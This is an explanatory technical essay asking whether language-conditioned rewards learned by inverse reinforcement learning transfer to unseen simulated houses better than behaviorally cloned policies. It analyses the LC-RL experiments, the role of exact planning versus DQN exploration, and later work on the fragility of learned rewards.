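# Do learned language-conditioned rewards transfer to new environments better than imitated policies?

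## Rewards, policies and what it means to transfer them

Instruction following is the problem of building an agent, such as a household robot or a simulated version of one, that carries out commands in ordinary language. Researchers often train such an agent on instructions paired with demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or a program carrying out each instruction. A learning program can extract either a policy or a reward function from those pairs. A policy maps the agent's observations and the instruction to an action. A reward function scores each situation by how well it serves the instruction, and a separate procedure then searches for behavior with a high total score.

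Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) argued in *From Language to Goals* that a reward transfers better than a policy to an environment the agent has never seen. Their example is a robot in a house with the instruction "go to the fruit bowl". Suppose the bowl is in the kitchen in the first house, four steps ahead and then left, and in a dining room at the end of a corridor in the second. A policy has to produce a different route in each house. The reward could be little more than a fruit-bowl detector that runs on the robot's camera images and outputs a high number when a bowl is close and a low one otherwise. The same detector would work in both houses.

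The example is a little unfair to policies, because a policy that takes camera images as input doesn't have to memorize a route. After demonstrations in enough houses, it might learn useful habits, such as heading for rooms that look like kitchens. But while the detector only has to judge the current view, the policy has to identify what the instruction refers to and also find a way there, and the agent fails if either part breaks in a new house.

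### States, observations and returns

Nearly all the work on this question models the problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics, a reward function and a discount factor. A state is a full description of the situation. For the robot, it might be a square on the floor plan, the direction the robot faces and whether it holds anything. The dynamics, written $T(s' \mid s, a)$, give the probability that state $s'$ follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. They depend partly on the layout, which is the arrangement of rooms, walls and objects, because the robot can't step forward if a wall is in the way.

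An observation is what the agent's sensors deliver in a state, such as a set of images. The difference between states and observations matters for transfer because a reward that assigns a high number to the state "row 4, column 7" is useless in a second house, where that square may be inside a cupboard. Fu and colleagues therefore make the reward depend on the observation, so that one function applies to houses that share no states.

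A reward function may depend on the state alone, on the state and the action, or on the whole transition from one state to the next (Arora and Doshi, 2018, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Here, a state-only reward means one that depends only on the state (or observation) and the instruction.

The agent's aim is a high expected return, which is the sum of rewards along its path with later rewards counting for less:

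$$r(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $\tau$ is the trajectory, the sequence of states and actions, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 10 that arrives after twenty steps adds about 8.2 to the return, so a short route to the bowl earns a higher return than a long one. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. The optimal policy may change if the reward or the dynamics change.

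### Copying the actions

Behavioral cloning is the direct way to get a policy from demonstrations. It treats the problem as ordinary supervised learning: the observation and instruction are the input, the demonstrator's action is the label, and training adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to minimize

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, \text{instruction})\right]$$

averaged over the recorded steps. Nothing in this procedure needs to know the dynamics, and the result is ready to run.

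The imitation loss measures how closely the policy matches the demonstrator's actions in the states the demonstrator visited, but success depends on how the agent acts in the states it reaches itself. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning methods, notes that a low imitation error doesn't guarantee successful execution, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the agent meets. One wrong turn can put the robot somewhere the demonstrator never visited, with no recorded action to copy, and in a new house the robot may start in such a place.

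### Inferring the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers from demonstrations a reward that would explain them. There are always many such rewards, a problem Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called degeneracy in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), the paper that set out the IRL problem in this form. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstration.

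Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, deals with part of the ambiguity by assuming a specific kind of imperfect demonstrator. The demonstrator picks whole paths at random, with probability

$$p(\tau) \propto \exp(r(\tau))$$

Two paths with equal total reward are then equally likely, and a path with one more unit of reward is about 2.7 times as likely. Mistakes are improbable under this model but never impossible, which suits recordings of real people. Learning means finding the reward under which the recorded paths are most probable. It goes in a loop:

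1. Start from some guess at the reward, $r_\theta$.
2. Compute how a demonstrator with that reward would behave, and how often each state and action would come up.
3. Compare those frequencies with the ones in the demonstrations. Raise the reward where the real demonstrator went more often than the model predicts, and lower it where the demonstrator went less often.
4. Repeat until the two match.

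In symbols, the update follows the gradient

$$\sum_{s,a} \left(\rho^{\text{demo}}(s,a) - \rho_\theta(s,a)\right) \nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(s,a)$$

where the two $\rho$ terms are the visit frequencies. The second step is expensive, because it amounts to solving a full planning problem every time the reward changes.

The simple formula for $p(\tau)$ is exact only when each action has only one possible outcome. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) illustrates the problem with a safe detour that always reaches the goal and a shortcut that reaches it half the time and ends in disaster the other half. Multiplying the formula by the transition probabilities treats the lucky outcome as something the agent can choose for a fixed penalty of log 2, roughly 0.7 units of reward. The formula can then predict that the demonstrator will take the shortcut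 even when the detour has a far higher expected return. Maximum causal entropy IRL fixes this by letting the demonstrator randomize over actions while leaving chance events to the dynamics. Fu and colleagues build on this version in their method, language-conditioned reward learning (LC-RL).

Neither version fully removes the ambiguity. Gleave and Toyer point out that rewards that fit the same demonstrations can still have different optimal policies, perhaps differing only in states the demonstrations never reached. If the fruit bowl is on the kitchen table in every training house, a fruit-bowl detector and a kitchen-table detector fit the demonstrations equally well, and we can tell them apart only in a house where the bowl is somewhere else.

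Some of the ambiguity is harmless, at least at home. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number (a "potential") to each state, and replace the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ with

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is potential-based shaping. Along a path the added terms cancel in pairs, and over an endless discounted path with bounded potentials they leave only $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent's actions can't change this term, which depends only on the starting state, so the same policy remains best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* and showed that shaping can cut learning time substantially by giving the agent hints on the way to a distant goal.

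Added rewards that are not based on a potential can backfire. In a lecture on that paper, Klassen (2016) describes an experiment in which a simulated cyclist received extra reward for riding toward the goal and no penalty for riding away from it, so it learned to ride in circles. With a potential, the agent loses as much reward moving away from the goal as it gained moving toward it. The guarantee depends on computing the added term from the states the agent actually visits. A learned reward may instead include the shaping as a fixed value for each state and action, calculated under the old dynamics. If the dynamics change, those fixed values can alter which policy is best.

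### The classical case for rewards

Ng and Russell gave the argument its best-known form. They wrote that reinforcement learning rests on the presupposition that a reward, rather than a policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task." People who repeat the line tend to leave out the word "presupposition". Ng and Russell were describing what the field takes for granted, and had no experiment on transfer in mind.

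Arora and Doshi argue that rewards are more robust than policies to changes in the environment. A policy depends on the old dynamics, so even a slight change, such as noisier movement, can make it unusable, and there is no straightforward way to revise it. The reward represents what the demonstrator wanted, which the noise doesn't affect. If the new environment contains new states, the reward only needs to be extended to them. That is hard when the new states are images of unfamiliar rooms, because extending the reward means recognizing a fruit bowl in a picture unlike any in training.

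A reward can cover many destinations with fewer parameters than policies need. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a road network that has $|S|$ junctions and $|A|$ roads leading out of each. A policy for reaching one destination needs a value for every road at every junction, which makes $|S||A|$ parameters. Each destination needs its own policy, so covering all $|S|$ junctions as destinations takes $|S|^2|A|$ parameters. A reward needs only $|S||A|$ parameters in total, to represent how drivers value each road, and a route planner can then find the best path between any two junctions.

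Ziebart and colleagues modelled a real network of this kind, the roads around Pittsburgh, with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions between them. At that size, a table of rewards would have 900,000 entries, and a table of policies for every destination would have 270 billion. They needed far fewer numbers than either table, because they described roads by 22 features, such as speed and number of lanes, and learned weights for those features from the GPS traces of 25 taxi drivers. The same weights served every destination. On trips held out from training, the model's most likely route overlapped with the driver's route for 79% of the distance, compared with 72% for a planner that chose the fastest route.

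This is good evidence that a reward can carry over from one goal to another on a known map, but weaker evidence for the claim about houses. The taxi model was given each trip's destination and had to learn only how drivers weigh one road against another. An agent told to find the fruit bowl has to learn what counts as arriving. The count also assumes that the reward and the policy are both stored as tables. A neural network that takes the instruction as an input shares its parameters across goals whether it outputs actions or rewards, so the factor of $|S|$ may shrink or disappear.

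More recent work keeps the classical argument but also accounts for errors. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study demonstrations from a controlled setting, such as drivers on a closed test track, and deployment in another, such as city streets. They assume that the two settings share one true reward but may differ in dynamics or discounting. The agent in the new setting optimizes the recovered reward instead of imitating the old policy. Because that reward is an estimate, the final policy can suffer from errors in the reward as well as imperfect knowledge of the new dynamics.

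### What a reward can't do alone

A cloned policy can act immediately, but a reward function can't choose actions on its own. In a robot in an unfamiliar hallway, the fruit-bowl detector would correctly indicate that no bowl is in view, but that doesn't determine which way the robot should go. Someone must first compute or train a new policy against the reward, a step called reoptimization. A learned reward that stays fixed during this step is called a frozen reward.

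Reoptimization takes time, and if it works by trial and error in the real world, it also involves mistakes, some of them dangerous. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may be the better choice where time or safety rules out reinforcement learning in the new environment. Reoptimization may also fail. Sapora and colleagues found that when modern deep-learning methods recover a reward from demonstrations, an agent trained from scratch on that reward often performs far worse than the demonstrator, even in the environment the demonstrations came from.

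### What changes, and what the agent may do on arrival

"Transfer to a new environment" covers three kinds of test. The mildest changes only the instruction, such as asking a robot in a familiar house to take a cup to a room where it has never had to take one. A harder test changes the layout and appearance, as when the robot moves to a new house. This technically changes the dynamics too, because the walls are in different places, but the robot's commands still move it the same way, and the main difficulty is recognizing things in unfamiliar images. The third kind changes the dynamics, possibly without changing the scene. For example, a robot with a disabled leg sees the same room but gets different results from the same commands. Recognition is easy in this case, but the learned reward may depend on how the old body moved.

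What the agent may do when it arrives varies just as much. It may have to act at once, with no further training. This is called zero-shot transfer, and it isn't possible with a reward alone. The agent may instead receive a complete map and compute the best policy from it, which is called exact planning. This takes no trial and error, but it requires evaluating the reward in every state, so for an image-based reward somebody has to supply the view from every square of the house. Or the agent may have to train by trial and error, with no map and only the frozen reward to guide it, and it may wander for a very long time before it first finds the bowl.

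LC-RL did better than a cloned policy in unseen simulated houses, but its best results came from exact planning on a full map, while the cloned policy had to act immediately without a map. The gap may come partly from the reward describing the task better and partly from the map. Separating the two effects would require giving the policy learner the map as well, or taking it away from both methods.

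## Simulated houses with a known map

Turning commands into rewards predates LC-RL. In *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015) built a system that learned from demonstrations which reward a command stood for, then used a planner to choose actions. They demonstrated it in new environments and on a robot with a different set of actions. A fixed list of movements, such as "forward three, turn left", would not have worked after either change.

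The rewards in this line of work came from templates that a designer wrote in advance. In *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment*, MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues give an example from a closely related system, where the reward is 1 if object *o* is in room *r* and 0 otherwise, with *o* and *r* left unspecified. For the command "take the yellow chair to the red room", the program has to select this template and add the conditions that *o* is yellow and *r* is red. The program does this by translating English into a small formal language, using a statistical model from machine translation.

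The reward is portable because it picks out rooms by conditions such as "is blue". *Accurately and Efficiently Interpreting Human-Robot Instructions of Varying Granularities* (Arumugam, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2017) describes what happens without such conditions. If training ties the words "blue room" to room number 1, and the blue and green rooms then swap places, the robot goes to the wrong room. The condition "is blue" still selects the right room after the swap.

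A portable reward doesn't help if the program picks the wrong reward for the command. *Learning to Interpret Natural Language Instructions* (Babeş-Vroman, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2012) describes an early prototype trained on six sentences for two tasks, walking to a green room and taking a star-shaped toy there. The model gave the new command "Go to green room" a probability about 480 times higher under the walking task than under the toy task, and the agent carried it out correctly. But the model also gave "Go with the star to green" a higher probability under the walking task, so the agent went to the green room and left the star behind. The error arose because the model counted words without regard to their order and gave too much weight to "go".

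These systems also needed a ready-made test for "is blue" or "is in the room" in every new environment. The simulated worlds supplied colors and room boundaries as part of the state, so the programs never had to recognize anything in a picture. Fu and colleagues kept the reward and the planner separate but replaced the templates with a neural network that takes images as input.

### How LC-RL trains the reward

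In LC-RL, a task is one command in one house. Training repeats these steps:

1. Pick a task, with its command and its demonstrations.
2. Run the reward network on the view from every state in the house, which gives each state a reward under that command.
3. Compute the best policy for those rewards by Q-iteration.
4. Compute how often that policy would visit each state and take each action, using the forward algorithm.
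5. Compare the result with the demonstrator's visits, and adjust the network to shrink the difference.

Q-iteration keeps a number $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state. This is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and behaves well afterwards. In the maximum-entropy setting, the program repeatedly recomputes

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$$

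where $V(s)$, the value of a state, is a softened version of the largest $Q$ in that state. Each round spreads the effect of a reward one step further through the house, and the program stops once the numbers settle. The resulting policy takes action $a$ with probability $\exp(Q(s,a) - V(s))$.

The forward algorithm starts with all the probability on the starting state and moves it through the house one time step at a time:

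$$\rho_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\rho_t(s)$$

Summing over the steps gives the predicted visits $\rho^*$. The maximum-entropy gradient then updates the network's parameters, weighting each state and action by the difference between demonstrated and predicted visits. The reward is now $r_\theta(o(s), a, \mathcal{L})$, where $o(s)$ is the view from state $s$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the command.

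Suppose the only choice is between a room with the fruit bowl and a room without it, and the demonstrator always picks the room with the bowl. An untrained network might give both rooms a reward of 0. The model then predicts that the demonstrator enters each room half the time, so the difference between the actual and predicted rates is +0.5 for the bowl room and −0.5 for the other. The update raises the reward for the view with the bowl and lowers it for the other view. Once the rewards are 1 and 0, the model predicts that the demonstrator picks the bowl room 73% of the time, and the difference shrinks to 0.27. At 3 and 0, the prediction rises to 95% and the updates become small.

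Q-iteration and the forward algorithm use the dynamics $T$, because predicting where a demonstrator would go depends on where the walls are. The reward network doesn't use $T$. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had trained a neural reward with the same two computations on simple benchmark problems. In their pseudocode too, both routines take the transition model as an input, while the network takes only state features. After training, scoring a view in an unmapped house requires only the images and the command.

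Fu and colleagues used exact computation because the alternative was to solve a full reinforcement learning problem inside every update. On the project's website, they explain that they wanted to study the language problem in isolation, and they compare their setup to training a robot in a laboratory, where a map is available, and then using the reward elsewhere. Even with a map, scoring every view was the slowest part of training. Images from the living room are the same whether a cup is in the kitchen or the bathroom, so they stored and reused these results, which made the reward computation 10 to 100 times faster.

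### One reward for many houses

A reward function defined on observations can be used in every house if the houses share an observation format and a set of actions. The reward network also needs an input that identifies the task. A numerical label for each task would work in training but would be meaningless for a new task, so LC-RL uses the language command, which stays fixed throughout an attempt.

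The agent receives four images at each position, facing north, south, east and west. The same convolutional network (a standard network for images) processes each one. Its last step, global pooling, keeps only the strongest response to each visual feature and discards where in the image the response occurred. The program adds up the four results. A second network processes the command word by word and produces a list of numbers of the same length. The reward is then

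$$r = \text{FC}\left(\Big(\sum_{d \in \{N,S,E,W\}} \text{CNN}(\text{img}_d)\Big) \odot e_{\text{language}}\right)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and FC is a final set of layers that outputs one number. The multiplication allows the command to control which visual features count. If one entry responds to fruit bowls, for example, the command "go to the fruit bowl" can amplify that entry and suppress the others.

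Fu and colleagues write the reward as $r_\theta(o, a, \mathcal{L})$, but the network they describe does not take the action $a$ as input. The reward is therefore state-only, which matters in later work on changed dynamics.

Discarding positions and directions makes sense for a reward, because the agent has reached the bowl whichever way it faces. With global pooling, which discards this information, LC-RL succeeded on 67.3% of training tasks and 49.7% of new tasks in the same houses, compared with 53.1% and 38.4% with a fully connected layer, which can preserve positions.

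### The houses and the commands

The houses came from SUNCG, a large collection of simulated indoor scenes. Fu and colleagues divided each house into a grid. The agent could step forward, turn left, turn right or interact with an object, and had 30 steps to finish.

Navigation tasks (NAV) had commands of the form "go to X", where X was a room or an object. Pick-and-place tasks (PICK) had commands of the form "move X to Y". The interact action picked up an object within a meter of the agent or dropped the one the agent was carrying. Each task had only one movable object, which could be in either of two places or in the agent's hands, so adding it only tripled the number of states.

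Fu and colleagues used 1,413 tasks (716 PICK and 697 NAV) with 14 objects and 76 house layouts. They trained on 1,004 of the tasks. Another 236 tested new combinations of objects and locations in the training houses, and the remaining 173 tested the agent in new houses. If tasks were spread evenly across the layouts, those 173 would come from only nine or ten houses.

LC-RL received 10 demonstrations for each training task. A program generated them by computing the optimal policy for a true reward of 10 on success and sampling from that policy. The demonstrations therefore did not reflect the odd habits or inconsistent goals of real people.

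Two other choices made the problem easier than the phrase "vision-based instruction following" in the paper's title might suggest. First, the network received semantic images, in which the simulator had labeled every pixel with one of 61 classes. The network still had to connect words to labels and judge when the agent was close enough, but it never had to recognize an unfamiliar shape as a bed. Second, the commands came from a fixed grammar, so they lacked the variety of human phrasing. Zhou and Small (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, later criticized the template commands and the reliance on known dynamics. *Bridging Language and Action* (2023), a survey of language-conditioned robot manipulation, credits LC-RL with transfer to "realistic environments", a description that fits the floor plans better than the agent's perfect labels.

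### Success rates with exact planning

Fu and colleagues compared LC-RL with four other methods:

- Optimal policy cloning is behavioral cloning with the exact optimal policy as its teacher.
- AGILE learns a reward by training a classifier to recognize when the agent has carried out an instruction, and trains its policy by trial and error.
- GAIL-Exact is a version of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's behavior from the agent's. Fu and colleagues used the classifier's output as a reward and computed policies exactly.
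- Reward regression trains a network directly on the true reward. This isn't possible in practice, since the true reward is what the other methods are trying to learn, but it gives an upper reference point.

The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs. Each cell lists the total, then NAV, then PICK. The last column is the total in new houses divided by the total in training.

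| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy cloning | 40.3 / 61.6 / 20.7 | 19.6 / 29.4 / 10.1 | 8.5 / 17.2 / 0.0 | 21% |
| AGILE | 18.0 / 40.9 / 0.0 | 16.8 / 34.1 / 0.0 | 15.1 / 30.6 / 0.0 | 84% |
| GAIL-Exact | 66.9 / 73.5 / 59.4 | 49.8 / 50.4 / 49.1 | 28.3 / 35.4 / 23.5 | 42% |
| LC-RL | 66.9 / 69.7 / 63.8 | 51.9 / 47.8 / 56.7 | 36.4 / 39.4 / 32.1 | 54% |
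| Reward regression | 86.1 / 85.0 / 87.0 | 74.1 / 67.0 / 82.5 | 65.7 / 62.3 / 70.6 | 76% |

In new houses, LC-RL succeeded more than four times as often as the clone. It had about 48 more successes in 173 tasks, a large difference even for a test of that size. Still, LC-RL failed on nearly two thirds of the tasks. Because its planner was perfect, those failures must come from the reward, which was too high in the wrong places or too low in the right ones.

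A method can keep most of its training success and still perform poorly. AGILE kept 84%, the largest share of any method, but its training success was low, and it completed no PICK tasks even in training. Fu and colleagues attribute its weak results to the difficulty of learning a reward while training a policy by trial and error.

Reward regression, which trains on the correct rewards, reached 65.7% in new houses, so correct rewards would have prevented many of LC-RL's failures there. But it scored 20 points lower in new houses than in training houses, which suggests that recognizing the goal in a new scene is hard even with correct rewards. Some of the remaining failures may come from ambiguous commands, such as "go to the bed" in a house with two beds.

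On PICK tasks, Fu and colleagues found that learned rewards often gave the agent credit for reaching the destination without putting the object down, which they say explains why PICK scores were much lower than NAV scores. LC-RL's scores only partly fit this account. Its PICK score was 6 points lower than its NAV score in training and 7 points lower in new houses, but 9 points higher on new tasks in familiar houses. The reward network also has to infer from the images alone whether the agent is holding something, which may contribute to the mistaken credit.

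### How much of the gap is transfer?

The cloned policy also did badly in the training houses, scoring 40.3% against LC-RL's 66.9%. The gap in new houses therefore comes partly from its failure to learn the training tasks well and partly from its failure to transfer.

If the clone had kept the same share of its training success as LC-RL, 54%, it would have scored about 22% in new houses, but it scored 8.5%. By this rough estimate, about 14 points of the 28-point gap come from the clone's lower success in training and about 13 from worse transfer.

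PICK tasks account for most of the clone's poor start. On NAV tasks the two methods began much closer together, with the clone at 61.6% and LC-RL at 69.7%. In new houses the clone fell to 17.2% and LC-RL to 39.4%. If the clone had kept the same share of its initial score as LC-RL did, it would have scored about 35%, so worse transfer explains roughly 18 of the 22 points between them. The navigation results are therefore better evidence of a difference in transfer than the totals, but we can't tell from them whether the reward or the planner was responsible.

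The comparison between LC-RL and GAIL-Exact comes closer to isolating the effect of the reward. Both used an exact planner and reached 66.9% in training, but in new houses LC-RL scored 36.4% and GAIL-Exact 28.3%. Fu and colleagues had expected this because a GAIL classifier learns to distinguish the demonstrator's behavior from the agent's current behavior. Its output needn't correspond to the true reward, even if it produces good behavior in the training houses.

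I wouldn't rely heavily on the size of that lead. It is about 14 tasks, and there is no measure of how much results varied between training runs.

The totals for new houses are also slightly inconsistent with the results for each task type. LC-RL's total implies that about 59% of the tasks were navigation, while GAIL-Exact's implies about 40%, although both methods should have faced the same tasks. With an even split, LC-RL's lead would be 6.3 points instead of 8.1. Both methods learn rewards, so comparing them can't settle whether rewards transfer better than policies.

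### Was the clone a fair opponent?

The cloned policy learned from the exact probabilities that the optimal policy assigned to each action, while LC-RL learned from only 10 sampled demonstrations per task. So a lack of good examples probably doesn't explain why the clone failed in the training houses. Fu and colleagues suspect that the commands made the task hard to learn. "Move the cup to the bathroom" contains no directions, so the policy has to learn how a goal translates into a route through each house.

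Because LC-RL used a planner, its agent did not have to search a new house for the goal. Suppose the agent starts in a bedroom, and the fruit bowl is in a dining room at the other end of the house. Before the agent takes a step, the program in effect searches the whole house by running the reward network on the view from every square, including those in the dining room. Q-iteration then uses the dynamics of the new house to compute the shortest path to the bowl.

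The clone sees only the view from the bedroom, which may not show whether the dining room is to the left or the right. If it doesn't, even a perfect understanding of the command wouldn't help. A person would look around and remember which rooms they had checked, but the clone's inputs cover only the present moment: the current images, the command, the direction it faces and whether it holds the object.

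PICK tasks depend even more on the planner. Fu and colleagues plot one learned reward for the command to bring the fruit bowl to the bathroom. The reward is highest in the bathroom once the agent has the bowl. Q-iteration computes values that account for the need to fetch the bowl, so they lead the agent to the bowl first and then to the bathroom. The cloned policy has to learn both stages from examples, and it completed no PICK tasks in new houses.

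The clone's network may also have handicapped it. To keep the comparison fair, Fu and colleagues gave it the same architecture as the reward, with extra inputs for the agent's orientation and whether it was holding the object. That architecture adds the four views together, so a doorway to the north and a doorway to the south can produce the same sum, and the agent's orientation doesn't reveal which view contained the doorway. This hardly matters for a reward, but a policy needs the doorway's direction to choose which way to turn.

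In a familiar house, the clone could partly avoid the problem by memorizing which combination of views belongs to which place. It would then navigate decently in training houses and much worse in new ones, which matches the table. This explanation is an inference from the formula, and Fu and colleagues report no test of a clone that kept the views separate. They chose the architecture by searching over designs for the reward, and a similar search for the policy might have favored a different one.

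Later work on imitation suggests that the clone's 8.5% isn't typical of imitated policies. *SPOC* (Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) trained an agent to imitate shortest paths in simulated houses. In new environments the agent explored, avoided obstacles and backtracked, and it also navigated in the real world without further training. This shows that copying shortest paths can produce an agent that searches an unfamiliar house, but not that policies transfer better than learned rewards, because the study didn't compare the two under LC-RL's conditions.

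A policy can also contain its own planner. *Value Iteration Networks* (2016) introduced a network with a built-in planning computation similar to Q-iteration, which generalized better to unseen problems than policies that only react to the current input. Cloning a policy with this kind of network would have given a closer match for LC-RL, but it might have needed far more houses. In an experiment for *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (2022), the same kind of network failed to generalize to 10 new mazes after training on 5 to 40 mazes, whereas *Value Iteration Networks* had used 5,000. LC-RL's dataset has 76 layouts in total, which is much closer to 40 than to 5,000.

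Q-iteration plans correctly in any house with known dynamics and needs no training data, so LC-RL could use all its data to learn what the commands meant. A policy has to learn to plan as well. When an accurate map of the new house is available, the experiment gives a good reason to prefer the reward, even if a better cloned policy would have narrowed the gap.

Fu and colleagues concede that a policy may be preferable where time or safety rules out reinforcement learning in the new environment. That concession doesn't apply to exact planning, which avoids both problems but requires a map. Without one, the agent has to learn its way around by acting. When Fu and colleagues tested LC-RL that way, its success in new houses fell to about the level of the cloned policy.

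## Training on a frozen reward without a map

To test LC-RL without a map, Fu and colleagues replaced Q-iteration with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates $Q(s,a)$ from the agent's own attempts, without the transition probabilities. The agent moves through the house, the frozen reward network scores the view after each step, and the DQN adjusts its estimates to match the rewards that follow. The DQN's inputs are the agent's position, its direction, and whether the agent is holding the object, so what the DQN learns in one house does not transfer to another.

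During training the agent follows an epsilon-greedy rule, usually taking the action with the highest estimated value so far and occasionally a random one. Fu and colleagues found that this rarely led to the goal, so they also tried potential-based shaping, with the optimal value function as the potential. This gives the agent feedback after every step on whether it has moved closer to the goal. Computing that potential requires the dynamics, so this shaping can't be used in an unmapped house. Fu and colleagues included it to show how hard the search is even with a good reward.

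The table gives success rates in percent. Reward regression is the network trained directly on the true reward.

| Reward | How the agent gets its policy | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC-RL | Exact planning | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| LC-RL | DQN with shaping | 12.9 | 14.1 | 14.9 |
| LC-RL | DQN | 8.0 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| Reward regression | Exact planning | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |
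| Reward regression | DQN with shaping | 54.7 | 58.9 | 57.5 |
| Reward regression | DQN | 7.5 | 8.3 | 9.2 |

Without shaping, LC-RL succeeded on 8.0% of tasks in new houses and the cloned policy on 8.5%, a difference of about one task in 173. LC-RL's DQN agent had also practiced in the house first, while the cloned policy had not. On this evidence, LC-RL's advantage over cloning disappears when the agent has no map.

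The DQN did equally badly in the training houses, so the new houses don't explain its failure. A planner using the same reward succeeded 66.9% of the time in the training houses, which means the agent was failing to learn from the reward even where it was mostly right.

### Failed searches and noisy rewards

Poor search alone can produce scores this low. With the regression reward, a planner completed 65.7% of the tasks in new houses, but the DQN completed only 9.2%. If a goal is 20 squares straight ahead, an agent that picks among its four actions at random will step forward only seven or eight times in 30 steps, on average. Fewer than two attempts in a million would contain the 20 forward steps it needs, and most of those would go in the wrong direction. An agent that never reaches the goal learns nothing from the reward there, however accurate it is.

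Shaping mostly solved this problem for the regression reward. Success in new houses rose to 57.5%, nearly 90% of the planner's score. With the same shaping, LC-RL rose only to 14.9%, about 40% of its planner's score, so LC-RL's learned rewards must also be harder to train on.

Fu and colleagues attribute this to noise. Their plots of rewards learned by IRL contain small bumps and dips that have nothing to do with the task. These hardly matter to a planner, because the large reward at the goal outweighs them. But an agent that hasn't found the goal has only these small variations to learn from.

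Suppose the agent has 30 steps, the discount factor is 0.99, and a goal worth 10 lies 20 steps away. The learned reward also contains an error that gives the agent 0.1 for each step it spends at the start. Walking to the goal is worth

$$10 \times 0.99^{20} \approx 8.2$$

and staying at the start for all 30 steps is worth

$$0.1 \times \frac{1 - 0.99^{30}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 2.6$$

A planner compares the two and goes to the goal. It can do slightly better by first spending its ten spare steps at the start, but it still reaches the goal. A learner that has never reached the goal has no data on the 8.2. In its experience, staying at the start has brought more reward than leaving, so it learns to stay.

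LC-RL's training does little to remove such an error. If staying and walking to the goal were the only two paths, the model would give staying a probability of about 0.4%. That is already close to how often the demonstrator stays, so the update that would correct the error is tiny.

The same numbers may explain why shaping helped LC-RL so little. If the potential comes from the true reward, it equals 8.2 at the start, so the shaping term is $0.99 \times 8.2 - 8.2$, or about −0.08, for standing still and zero for a step toward the goal. The spurious 0.1 more than cancels the penalty, so the immediate feedback still slightly favors standing still.

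Epsilon-greedy exploration is also a weak way to search a house. An agent that kept track of where it had been could build its own map and plan on it, which should bring success back toward 36.4%. Fu and colleagues expect better exploration methods to make their approach work, but they didn't test any. The 8.0% success rate is therefore a result for one simple learner, and one that explores better might succeed much more often with the same reward.

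### Rewards that suit only one policy

LC-RL recomputes the best policy from scratch after every change to the reward. That is impractical for a robot with continuous joint angles, so many newer methods, including GAIL, alternate small changes to the policy with small changes to the reward. Late in training, the classifier that supplies the reward compares the demonstrator with an already competent policy, and it may no longer give low scores to the clumsy behavior it penalized earlier. A new policy starts out clumsy and needs those low scores to improve.

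Sapora and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. They learned a reward for each robot with a GAIL-style method, froze it, and trained a new policy from scratch on the same robot. The ant ended with a negative score under the true reward. The other three stopped improving at a mediocre level, and Sapora and colleagues suspect more training might never have helped.

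They made three changes to the way the reward is learned:

- They stored the behavior of all earlier policies and trained the classifier on the whole history, so that it would not forget what bad behavior looks like.
- They trained an ensemble of five classifiers, each with data from a different policy, and used the average output as the reward.
- They restarted the policies at random moments, less often as training went on, so that the classifiers kept seeing beginners.

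With five policies and five classifiers, the correlation between the learned and true rewards in the states the agent visited was 0.14 for the original method and 0.67 for the improved one. Most of the improvement came from the restarts. Adding only the restarts to the original method raised the correlation to 0.63, and removing them from the improved method lowered it to 0.25. Giving the original method a larger reward network didn't help, so the failure wasn't due to limited capacity. Policies trained from scratch on the improved rewards performed much better, although the walker and the ant still learned slowly.

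A similar failure occurs with rewards learned from preferences. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) fitted a reward to the choices of a simulated judge, which picked the better clip from each pair of short clips. They tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They varied how long the original policy trained while the reward was being learned, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, but kept the number of comparisons the same.

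Longer training improved the original policy, but a new policy trained on the resulting frozen reward did worse. With 8 million steps, most of the clips showed good running, so the reward network was trained on few examples of the progression from bad running to good. McKinney and colleagues think it overfitted to skilled behavior and gave untrained policies a poor training signal. This supports Sapora and colleagues' explanation, but only by analogy, because preference comparisons can include bad behavior, while expert demonstrations contain almost none.

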